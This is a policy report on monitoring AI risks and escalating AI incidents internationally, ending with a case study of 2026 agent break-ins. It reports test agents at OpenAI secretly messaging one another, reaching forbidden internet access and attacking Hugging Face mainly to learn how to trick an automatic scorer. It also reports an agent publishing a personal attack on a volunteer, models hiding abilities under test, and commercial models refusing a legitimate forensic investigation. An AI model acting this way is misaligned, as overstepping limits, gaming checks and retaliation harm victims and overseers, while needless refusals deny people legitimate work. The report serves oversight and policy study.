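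When a model completes nearly all the longest tasks in a test, the result gives a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound. If the length of tasks models could complete had kept doubling every four months from 16 hours in March, it would have reached 64 hours by November. It could also have levelled off at 20 hours. METR's tasks would give much the same result in both cases, so an official who looked only at the chart might mistake the limit of the test for a limit of the technology.

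Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive because someone has to pay skilled people to do them to find out how long they take. Three people working on each of ten 40-hour tasks would need 1,200 hours, or about 30 working weeks, before any model had attempted one. By then, those tasks might also be too easy to measure what the models can do.

The staff of a watching brief could prepare for this by commissioning a new test while the old one still works, then running both on the same models so that the two series can be joined. They would have to do this early, because developers retire old models. In the meantime, they should publish a result like METR's as a lower bound.

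### Who collects and who analyses

In a September 2025 article for the International Peace Institute's Global Observatory, Fournier-Tombs describes four ways the UN has monitored risks. The methods differ in who gathers the data and who interprets it.

| Approach | Who collects | Who analyses | Example | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global assessment | UN | UN | Climate assessments by the IPCC | Can miss national conditions |
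| UN assessment of each country | UN | UN | Hunger classification | Needs a lot of money and coordination with national agencies |
| National self-assessment | National bodies | National bodies, after which the UN compiles the results | WHO on epidemics, the IAEA on nuclear safety | Cheaper for the UN, but reports can be uneven, late or incomplete |
| Shared data hub | UN | National bodies | The World Bank's Climate Change Knowledge Portal | Useful only to countries with people who can analyse the data |

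Fournier-Tombs names no drawback of the data hub, so the one given here is inferred. Two ministries could also draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. She expects the UN Panel to begin with a global assessment and suggests adding national ones later. An existing observatory, such as the OECD's or UNESCO's, could assess countries on the Panel's behalf and publish the data for others to use.

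National self-assessment works better for AI's effects within a country than for the capabilities of frontier models. A labour ministry knows more about local employment than any UN office. But nearly all governments would only be repeating what they had read about the most capable models, because the companies that hold the facts are concentrated in the United States and China. Fournier-Tombs also argues that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk. That is true of harms to users, but an AI agent can attack a hospital network in a country where hardly anyone uses AI.

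Her call for yearly comparisons conflicts with the need to replace tests as models become too capable for them. Running old and new tests together for a time reduces this conflict but does not remove it.

In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory* (2023), Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a single body to do much of this work. It would keep a standard incident database and a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, gather shared data on spending and uses, and run working groups on AI's impact. It would also offer policy options and publish an annual report. Mulgan and colleagues thought the world was not ready for a global regulator but could agree on a body that established facts. No single institution took on all these functions, which are now spread among bodies with different members and definitions, though the register is the part most clearly missing.

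### Monitoring what companies do not release

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has a wider aim, which its contributors call ecosystem monitoring. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, so the document reflects views from both American and Chinese industry. It lists research priorities and is not binding.

According to Bengio and colleagues in Singapore, some of the most consequential uses of AI take place inside the companies that develop it. Developers first use their strongest models internally to write software, run experiments and check other models' safety, with no outside oversight. A government that starts monitoring a model at its release may therefore be months late. Bengio and colleagues propose secure technical systems that would let outside authorities see internal uses above a legal threshold. They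 also want basic measures that don't yet exist, such as what share of research effort comes from AI rather than people, how often AI systems subvert controls, and whether automated safety work keeps pace with automated capability work.

Other methods would monitor AI from outside the company that develops it. Cloud companies can see who rents large amounts of computing power. Hidden statistical marks in a model's output or weights can help investigators trace a harmful copy to its origin. Identity credentials for agents would let a website's owner see whose agent had visited, although some popular agents already ignore the standard file that websites use to ask automated visitors to stay away. The Singapore group concedes that determined adversaries can evade most of these methods.

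It estimates that models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. This could be directly useful for monitoring between annual reports, because it gives governments a rough deadline for preparing defences once a closed model first shows a dangerous skill. An annual report could easily arrive after that deadline, when downloadable models also have the skill and nobody can withdraw it.

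### Faster ways to publish

The *International AI Safety Report* had two short updates in late 2025, called Key Updates. The October update covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management. The format let the writers revise part of their assessment without redoing all of it. But the October update came about nine months after the first full edition, long enough for more than two doublings at the four-month rate. In February 2026 Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser on the report, said the project was moving towards "real-time" evidence, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

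The UN Panel's first thematic brief, issued in September 2026, covered the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face (dpa-AFX, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*). It came about two months after the break-in became public, and its figures of around 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files match those METR had published in August. The Panel was therefore interpreting an event that others had already detected and investigated. This was useful to governments without their own experts, but it did not give them early warning.

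Government institutes have more direct evidence, because some of them test models before release. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests. One, on how AI agents behave in different languages, showed that the institutes ran and scored the same task differently. Britain's institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for others to use.

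The network could supply a watching brief with repeated measurements that don't depend on a developer's own account. It is less suited to publishing the brief, because China is not a member, access to unreleased models usually depends on the developer's consent, and an institute that has promised a company confidentiality may be unable to share its findings with foreign counterparts.

### The EU panel's qualified alert

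Independent experts have a stronger tool in the EU, where the AI Act lets a scientific panel send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. Under the grounds reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel must have reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk.

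The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the whole panel, 31 of its 60 members, must approve it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, counted from when it considers the alert complete, and it can ask for more information first. It may close the alert or, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or require changes.

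Some details weaken the arrangement. The AI Office must give reasons for refusing a request for company information, which the panel can make with the support of a third of its members, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert. Members receive pay for tasks the AI Office requests, so they are apparently not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. However, the panel excludes anyone employed by or under contract to an AI provider, which is a stricter rule than the UN Panel's.

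No alert had become public by late November 2026. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts during the year before its full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission appointed the experts only on 1 June, two months before those powers began, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The AI Office then used its new powers without an alert, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

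The panel has had influence in a less formal way. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October and afterwards contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions those questions but no alert. This is good evidence that the panel has issued no alerts, but not proof, because alerts are not named among the documents its secretariat must publish.

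### Whether frequent bulletins would raise false alarms

More frequent reporting produces more false warnings. Suppose a bulletin tracks 20 measures, and each has a 5 per cent chance of crossing its warning line in any issue through random variation. An annual bulletin will then produce an average of one false warning a year, and a monthly bulletin 12. After a few false warnings, officials may stop reading the bulletin.

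A higher warning threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real events. In an invented example, developers release 200 models or major updates in a year, and ten bring a dangerous new ability. A low threshold on a test catches nine of the ten but also flags 20 per cent of the harmless releases. A high threshold catches six of the ten and flags only 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The last row adds a second test that correctly sorts 90 per cent of the releases flagged at the low threshold. Results are rounded.

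| Rule | Warnings | Correct | False | Dangerous releases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 47 | 9 | 38 | 1 |
| High threshold | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Low threshold, then a second test | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Checking each warning with a second test before publishing it loses one correct warning and removes 34 false ones. WHO's analysts similarly reduce hundreds of thousands of signals to a handful of verified outbreaks. The benefit depends on the two tests failing for different reasons. If a model recognises both as tests and hides its ability, both will give the same wrong result.

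Delay also causes errors, and for trend figures these can be larger than the errors from publishing quickly. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling choice and cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A bulletin that had used the January figures would have needed a correction, but with estimates doubling every four months, the error equalled less than six weeks of growth. A year-old figure would have been too low by a factor of eight. Waiting a few days for a second test is easier to justify when the claim is that a named model can help build a weapon, because if the claim is wrong, the developer could lose customers and a government might restrict the product before anyone corrects it.

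## When an AI incident should become an international matter

National regulators and companies can handle most AI incidents on their own, but a few need action in other countries, and officials have to identify these before anyone knows the full damage. To do this, they need escalation criteria, which are stated conditions for moving an incident from national handling to international coordination. AI laws so far specify only when a company must report to a regulator. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when to escalate an incident internationally and tries them on ten cases.

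### Rules borrowed from eight regimes

The researchers compared the EU AI Act, its Code of Practice and California's SB 53 with eight regimes from other fields, covering disaster relief, public health, cybersecurity, computer failures in finance, systemically important banks, banks' operational losses, nuclear safety, and accidents in aviation and the chemical industry. They kept a criterion if it mattered to the decision to escalate, had a precedent, and relied on information that officials could realistically have at the time.

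Some of the AI criteria clearly draw on reporting rules from other fields. The list of AI events that go straight to escalation is based on WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to count small computer failures together if they share a cause and occur within six months of one another, and the AI criteria treat small incidents in much the same way. The practice of sharing near misses comes from aviation and the chemical industry. The nuclear Convention is a precedent for making the duty to warn other countries depend on whether harm may cross a border, however severe the accident is at home.

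Gomez and colleagues propose escalating only incidents that one country can't handle alone. An incident qualifies if harm has already occurred in several countries, if stopping it requires action abroad, or if permanent damage in one country has consequences for others. They also propose a milder response, an alert, for when a country lacks the expertise, information or legal power to deal with an incident, or when other developers should check their own systems for the same fault.

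### The eight steps

Assessors go through the criteria in order and stop once they have a reason to escalate.

| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was an AI system part of the cause? | Discard if the assessors are fairly sure it was not; otherwise record their confidence and continue |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue, since the criteria exclude no field |
| 3 | Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or stop a system? | Escalate at once if any answer is yes |
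| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? | If yes, assess them together |
| 5 | Has harm of any kind reached Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate if yes |
| 6 | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that needs action abroad? | Escalate if yes; some milder cases get an alert |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate if yes |
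| 8 | Did someone narrowly avert severe harm from a fault that other developers' or countries' systems may share? | Alert if yes; otherwise discard |

The third step can apply before anyone is hurt. A developer may discover that a thief has copied a model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them, so it may never learn of the injury that SB 53 requires before a report is due. Gomez and colleagues argue that immediate escalation is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage.

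In the fifth step, assessors rate harm as negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic, using a scale from the MIT AI Risk Repository. They rate each of ten kinds of harm separately, including physical injury, financial loss, loss of privacy and damage to democratic norms. The scale fills a gap between the laws, because the EU mostly sets no numerical threshold for "serious" harm, while California's threshold for catastrophic risk excludes everything short of mass casualties or enormous losses.

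If harm is still spreading at the sixth step, the assessors work out how. It may be spreading because many businesses depend on the same faulty model, because other people can reproduce the harmful behaviour by prompting or retraining a different model, or because of how AI systems interact with each other and with users. An incident that crosses borders but needs no foreign action gets an alert, but is escalated instead if the spreading harm is irreversible.

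It is often hard to judge early on whether the damage from an incident will be permanent. Suppose someone has slipped false records into a model's training data. The developer can block the source in a day, but removing the effect may mean retraining the model, and people who relied on its answers may never learn that those answers were wrong. Gomez and colleagues therefore ask separately whether someone can halt the process, regain control, restore the technology and repair the social damage. Assessors start from the worst estimate that fits the first reports and revise it as they learn more. An unnecessary alarm does some harm, but downgrading an incident too early can permanently rule out some responses.

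The levels and time limits are adjustable. A cautious government could escalate at Level 3 without changing the order of the questions.

### A leaked database

In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. The database held about 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private messages and 1.5 million access tokens, the keys that let software use an account. An intruder could have impersonated people's agents, some of which had permission to handle money. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing about the exposure.

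At step 1, it is doubtful that AI contributed to the incident, because a badly protected database is an ordinary security failure. The assessors record low to medium confidence and continue. Nothing excludes the case at step 2. At step 3, they find that no model has helped with a weapon, no weights are missing and no developer has lost control of a model. At step 4, they find no earlier incident with the same cause.

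At step 5, Gomez and colleagues found harm to privacy and possible financial loss, but only at Level 2 or 3, so they answered no. They also answered no at steps 6 and 7, because Moltbook had closed the leak before any known misuse. Step 8 results in an alert, because a criminal who found the database first could have caused Level 4 or 5 harm and other agent platforms could have the same weakness. If a thief had used the tokens to move money, the incident would have been escalated at step 5.

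Two of these answers are open to question. Only Moltbook's access logs could show whether somebody malicious got in before Wiz, so the choice between an alert and an escalation depends on records held by the company that caused the leak. The other uncertain answer is at step 6. The email addresses probably belonged to people in several countries, and the rule as written requires escalation for any confirmed harm in two or more countries, however minor. Under that rule, a chatbot error that cost two customers in different countries $50 each would be an international matter. DORA avoids this problem by also requiring that a failure affect a critical service. For AI, a minimum of Level 3 at step 6 would probably be enough.

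### When small incidents add up

The fourth step allows for harms that look minor one at a time. Gomez and colleagues group incidents by three kinds of root cause, each with its own time window:

- a technical cause, such as the same model, dataset or component: about 30 days
- a shared context, such as companion chatbots or the same group of victims: about 60 days
- a shared capability, where different models independently show the same behaviour, such as flattering users: about 90 days

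The windows differ because a company can quickly trace two failures to one component, while it takes longer to notice that rival companies' models are failing in the same way.

Also in January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak it produced about 6,700 an hour, and regulators in 12 jurisdictions opened investigations. A single image would not reach Level 4. The paper's record of the case rates the combined harm at Level 3, so the incident escalates only because it crossed borders. Its discussion rates the same harm at Level 4 to 5. The scale has no good measure of humiliation or distress and makes no adjustment for child victims. Officials in different countries will probably disagree on ratings too, since the paper itself gives two for the same case.

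It is hard to decide when an incident should become an international matter partly because it is unclear how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list several open problems, including when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model that is spread across many people or deployments. Depending on the answers, Grok's images count either as one severe incident, which would reach other governments, or as many minor ones, which would not.

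Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors such as mania or psychosis. ChatGPT is sold almost everywhere, so any harm it does to them always crosses borders, and step 6 would keep it escalated permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harm as banks treat fraud, by setting a normal range and escalating only when the harm rises above it. This requires companies to measure the same thing. Anthropic found severe "disempowerment potential", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but that figure can't be added to OpenAI's, which counts users. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that even imperfect working definitions would give governments something to use and refine.

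Fixed time windows can also close too soon. Intelligence analysts and journalists linked four incidents to one Russian influence campaign months or years after some of them had happened. The criteria have no way to reopen an old case when new evidence connects it to a recent one, though one would be easy to add.

### Who has to know what

No one can apply an escalation rule without seeing the facts it depends on. The table is based on the paper's findings about where those facts are.

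| What the assessors need to know | Who can find out |
|---|---|
| Whether weights are missing, or a system no longer obeys its developer | The developer |
| How much harm one deployment has done | The developer or operator in part; victims, hospitals and police for the rest |
| Whether incidents share a component | Often a single company |
| Whether rival companies' models are failing alike | A central body that receives data from all of them |
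| Whether a foreign state is behind several incidents | Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors |
| Whether the affected country can cope | That country's government, if it has assessed itself beforehand |

Public databases can't fill these gaps quickly. The OECD's news monitor processes events one to four days after they first appear, and more than a third of recent incidents in the AI Incident Database have no known developer. Companies could share totals, such as how often each kind of failure occurred, without revealing how their models work. For the last row, Gomez and colleagues point to the WHO's annual self-assessment, in which countries rate 15 capacities using 35 indicators. No such record exists for AI, so an official would have to guess whether a neighbouring country has anyone able to investigate a failing model.

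Sidhu and colleagues ask how companies, cloud providers and public bodies should divide responsibility for monitoring when each sees only some of the signs, and whether they should all classify incidents the same way. The second question matters for escalation because if one country's assessors rate an event Level 3 and a neighbouring country's assessors rate it Level 4, only the neighbour will ask for help, even if the fault began in the first country.

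### How far the ten tests go

Five of the ten cases were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. These results are hard to assess because the same researchers wrote the rules, chose the cases and judged the answers, and had no independent verdict for comparison. They recommend exercises with policymakers and developers as a next step.

They discarded a case about Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets as out of scope, although their second step excludes no field. They also discarded a school shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but had not told the police, because the activity fell short of its threshold for a credible and imminent risk. On the known facts, AI did not cause the shooting, so step 1 excludes it. A regime meant to cover warnings that companies hold, as well as harm their products cause,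 would need a separate rule for such cases.

### Beside the health and nuclear rules

| | Proposed AI criteria | IHR, Annex 2 | INES |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is judged | Whether an incident needs a response from several countries | Whether an event may be of international concern | How severe an event is |
| Decision rule | One yes at step 3, 5, 6 or 7 is normally enough | Two yes answers out of four, except for diseases that are always notifiable | The highest result under three headings |
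| Who judges | Not settled | National health officials | A national officer |
| How fast | At once for step 3; no other deadline | 48 hours to assess an urgent report, then 24 to notify | Within 24 hours if possible, for Level 2 and above or events of interest abroad |
| Near misses | Alert, if the averted harm was severe and others may share the fault | Can count as events before anyone is ill | Up to Level 3 |
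| What follows | Escalation, alert or discard, with no legal force | A duty to notify WHO | A public rating, with no legal duty |

Governments would find the gaps in the first column hardest to fill. Gomez and colleagues deliberately left institutions for later work, but a reluctant company or ministry can easily delay if a rule has no judge or deadline.

The AI criteria also lack Annex 2's question about whether an event is unusual or unexpected. In February 2026, after a volunteer rejected its code, an AI coding agent researched him and published a personal attack on him. Gomez and colleagues classed this as an alert because retaliation by agents could cause severe harm on a larger scale. But step 8 applies only when someone narrowly averted severe harm, which nobody did here. A question about novelty would have led to the same alert more directly. It would also catch strange behaviour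 whose danger nobody can yet estimate, just as nobody could estimate the danger of SARS when it first appeared.

### Evidence in a company's logs

Swedish detectors revealed the Chernobyl release, and a traveller's blood test can reveal an epidemic in another country, but the evidence of an AI failure often sits on one company's servers. In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group linked to the Chinese state was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic built the system, detected the campaign, investigated it and published the account. Outside researchers couldn't verify its main claims. The victims' records may show a break-in but not what instructions the model received.

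A legal duty to keep logs and open them to an independent investigator would solve much of this problem, but only where a government has authority over the company. Other states would still depend on that government for information, much as they depend on a health ministry that has the only samples of a virus. Harms that happen in public are more like radiation, because outsiders can sometimes detect them. The Russian campaign left hardly any trace in developers' systems, but a French agency that tracks foreign disinformation helped uncover it from outside.

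### Harm without a common unit

People who rate nuclear incidents can express different radioactive releases in one unit, but there is no accepted rate for converting stolen identities into injuries or false news stories into deaths. With better reporting forms, countries can count each kind of harm in the same way, but they would still have to decide how many privacy breaches equal one death, which is a moral and political choice.

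Escalating an incident doesn't require a common unit of severity. Health officials decide whether to notify WHO by answering the four questions in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, which set no numerical threshold. The lack of a unit is a much bigger problem for a severity scale, which has to rank different kinds of events.

### Failures that arrive everywhere at once

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. This was not an AI incident, but an update to a widely used AI model could cause harm as quickly, well within the three days that the health rules allow for an urgent event.

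Automatic triggers would work better here than shorter deadlines, which help only a little. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices move too sharply, without waiting for officials to confer. A developer could similarly agree in advance when it will suspend a model, and tell governments as it does so. This could make AI easier to contain than a disease when the model runs on the developer's own computers, since nobody can switch off a virus. Suspension would not stop copies that people have already downloaded, so for those an early notice can only help potential victims protect themselves.

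### Reports that attackers could use

An AI incident report can give attackers a method, as can a bulletin on safeguard tests, whereas a neighbouring country that learns how much iodine escaped from a reactor can't use the figure to cause another accident. Sidhu and colleagues ask how the information in a report should vary from one stage to the next. One possible answer is the approach in the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

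For AI, the first notice could name the affected product and tell its users what to switch off. The method of exploiting the flaw would go to fewer people, and would be shared more widely only after a repair. This should work well when a repair exists, but some weaknesses affect many models and no developer knows how to remove them, so the details would stay dangerous indefinitely. Governments also run hacking operations, and a company has some reason to fear that an official who receives a description of a flaw will pass it to colleagues who want to use it. Limiting who receives the description reduces that risk but can't remove it.

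### A national regime with powers to investigate

Someone in one country has to establish that an AI incident took place before anyone can escalate it internationally. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a US government agency the power to do this. The proposal draws on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and it covers only extreme threats from frontier systems already released to the public.

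Before release, the developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the system cannot help a technically skilled user with no security training to find and exploit a flaw in realistic conditions. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. If a student with no such training used the system to break into a test network, the developer would have to report it, even though nobody was harmed.

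The developer would notify the agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, then question the model extensively, examine some of its internal workings, and read relevant documents and test results. It could then require every relevant developer to fix the weakness it had found.

This definition covers near misses and does not require a unit for measuring harm. But because the developer writes the claims, a company that made few or vague claims would have few incidents to report, so the agency would need to set a minimum list. Ortega does not specify which threats the case should cover.

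The argument for copying the nuclear model is weaker. Ortega groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and biological research because the worst case in each could kill thousands of people within months. For nuclear power, Ortega cites a 1975 American study that estimated 3,000 early deaths from the worst reactor accident. Similar death tolls are a good reason for strict rules, but they don't show that the same rules will work. Ortega also judged in early 2025 that publicly available AI systems posed little such danger, so the comparison relied on a forecast about future systems.

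A regime like this would give other countries a well-informed office to contact. But the national security label could make that office less willing to share information, since agencies tend to classify what they learn about threats. The proposal would need to give the office a separate duty to pass on the facts that foreign victims need.

### Whether AI needs its own INES

Several groups have drawn up severity levels for AI events. The Future Society, a non-profit, defines an incident as contained and recoverable, an emergency as fast-moving, and a crisis as causing large-scale harm, often across borders or sectors. The OECD has three similar terms, and database curators use MIT's five levels to classify past events.

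A simple public scale would help people judge how serious an AI incident is. The first accounts of a serious failure tend to come from the press and the company responsible, and neither is neutral. A low rating could calm fears about an odd but harmless event. If the rating authority had to publish its reasons with each rating, other countries could also question them.

The first objection is that assessors found no single category in which either the Grok images or the psychological harm linked to chatbots clearly reached Level 4, although regulators and the public treated both as severe. Even with fixed definitions, the MIT project found that its human and AI raters disagreed on severity 20 per cent of the time. Sidhu and colleagues raise the longer-term problem of keeping categories meaningful as the technology changes while keeping old and new records comparable.

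A single number is also a poor way to describe future danger. An AI scale that capped the ratings of near misses, as INES does, would give a modest rating to the theft of a dangerous model's weights just when other governments most needed to act. International aid agencies had a related problem with their three levels of emergency, and in 2018 they replaced the levels with a single decision on whether to mobilise the whole system.

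These objections are strongest against a scale that triggers action, and INES doesn't trigger any. An AI scale with the same limited purpose seems worth trying for deaths, injuries, financial losses and damage to infrastructure, because assessors can count these. It should rate the harm done and the remaining danger separately, and someone other than the company or its regulator should assign the ratings. The Moltbook leak might have rated 2 for harm and 4 for danger on the morning Wiz found it. The danger rating could have come down by evening, after the database was closed.

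## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Other companies soon disclosed break-ins by their own agents. No treaty required anyone to warn a foreign government, so the dates people found out show how reporting works when it depends mostly on the companies involved.

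### From the first message to the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the trouble to earlier training runs. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a file it couldn't reach, and within a day others had found such notes and begun writing their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around the same time an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

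On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents in the ExploitGym test and saw that they were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity brought down an internal software service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They shut the service down and reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July. Tests resumed the next day, while the managers responsible for incident response still didn't know how much the agents' messages mattered.

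Agents set up a new message board on 8 July and got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous agents had breached its systems. It said that it had told law enforcement and that it did not know which model had powered the agents.

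OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity inside its network, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

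| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for others | 0 |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access | 14 |
| 27 June | Monitoring raises an alert; the test continues | 46 |
| 11 July | Agents start to compromise Hugging Face's production systems | 60 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 65 |
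| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 70 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, as do the research groups METR and Redwood Research | 106 |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its first thematic brief | 132 |

### When the 24 hours would begin

OpenAI either met a 24-hour notification rule or missed it by nearly eight weeks, depending on which event the 24 hours are counted from. The table shows the number of days from each possible deadline to 20 July, when OpenAI first told an outside organisation what its agents had probably done.

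| Event that starts the clock | Notice due | Days late on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees forbidden internet access | 27 May | 54 |
| Monitoring raises an alert | 28 June | 22 |
| Responders find that an internal service is compromised | 6 July | 14 |
| The break-in at Hugging Face begins | 12 July | 8 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 21 July | 0 |

The health rules allow 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 hours to report it, so the alert of 27 June would have required a notice by 30 June. But the on-call staff did assess the alert, and they saw no reason even to stop the test. A reporting deadline that runs from the assessment favours a company that assesses quickly and finds nothing.

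A better trigger would be something staff can observe without judging how serious it is, such as an agent reaching a network that its operator had closed to it. The reporting period would then have started in May. On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary practices that come close to this. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the practices define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without anyone having directed it. The May sighting would probably qualify, though a company could still dispute whether the action was "significant".

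An earlier notice might have helped. If it had been sent on 28 June, a regulator would have received it 13 days before the break-in and could have asked why the test was still running. But reporting that early would also give regulators many reports about agents that strayed without causing harm.

In its disclosure of 21 July and its updates later that month, OpenAI said it was informing Hugging Face, the software vendor, the owners of other affected services, and its own safety committee. Neither the disclosure nor the updates mention telling any government.

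### Each company had half the evidence

Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. Hugging Face learned what the agents had done, but not whose they were.

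OpenAI had the agents' logs but didn't know that the agents had broken in anywhere. When OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke on 17 July, neither connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. They did so three days later by comparing credentials, and Hugging Face then reported that the address of an OpenAI server had also appeared in its investigation. If Hugging Face had found that address by 16 July, an office that collected such traces could have asked OpenAI about it the same day, without needing any power to inspect either company.

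Relying on victims to notice intrusions is risky. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests. Two of the three did not know until Anthropic called them, according to Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days*.

### What an outside panel could have known

An expert panel without access to company records would have learned about the breach in stages.

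| Date | Facts that became available |
|---|---|
| Before 16 July | Nothing about the agents |
| 16 July | Autonomous agents had breached Hugging Face and reached some internal data and credentials; no sign of tampering with public models; developer unknown |
| 21 July | The agents ran on OpenAI models, which were taking a test with reduced safeguards |
| 28–29 July | The agents had also used accounts on other services; Hugging Face published its technical reconstruction |
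| 5 August | Agents had been exchanging messages since May, and had compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July |
| 26 August | OpenAI had missed warnings in May and June; outside researchers described the agents' numbers and reasoning |

Public bodies that monitored AI incidents had no better information. The OECD news monitor's 20 July entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, classed the breach as an AI incident but could not name the agent's developer. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team, based its 21 July notice, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), on Hugging Face's public statements.

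Some of the early information was also wrong. OpenAI (2026) first described one of the models as "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype never meant for release. It also said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions, and Fortune (2026) was still giving that explanation on 29 July. The researchers who later read the agents' reasoning found that the agents already had a way to produce answers. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

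A panel that published a brief in July would therefore have misdescribed the main motive, which turned out to be the most worrying part. This is a reason to limit a first notice to the systems affected, the dates and what users should do, and to describe motives only after someone independent has read the logs.

### An inquiry on the company's terms

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 to 13 July. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board that week joined the attack on Hugging Face.

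OpenAI chose the dates, which excluded the warnings of May and June. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists other questions the agreement left out, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach went and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The researchers took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their findings on the agents' reasoning are therefore the best independent evidence about the incident, but OpenAI is the main source for what its staff knew and when.

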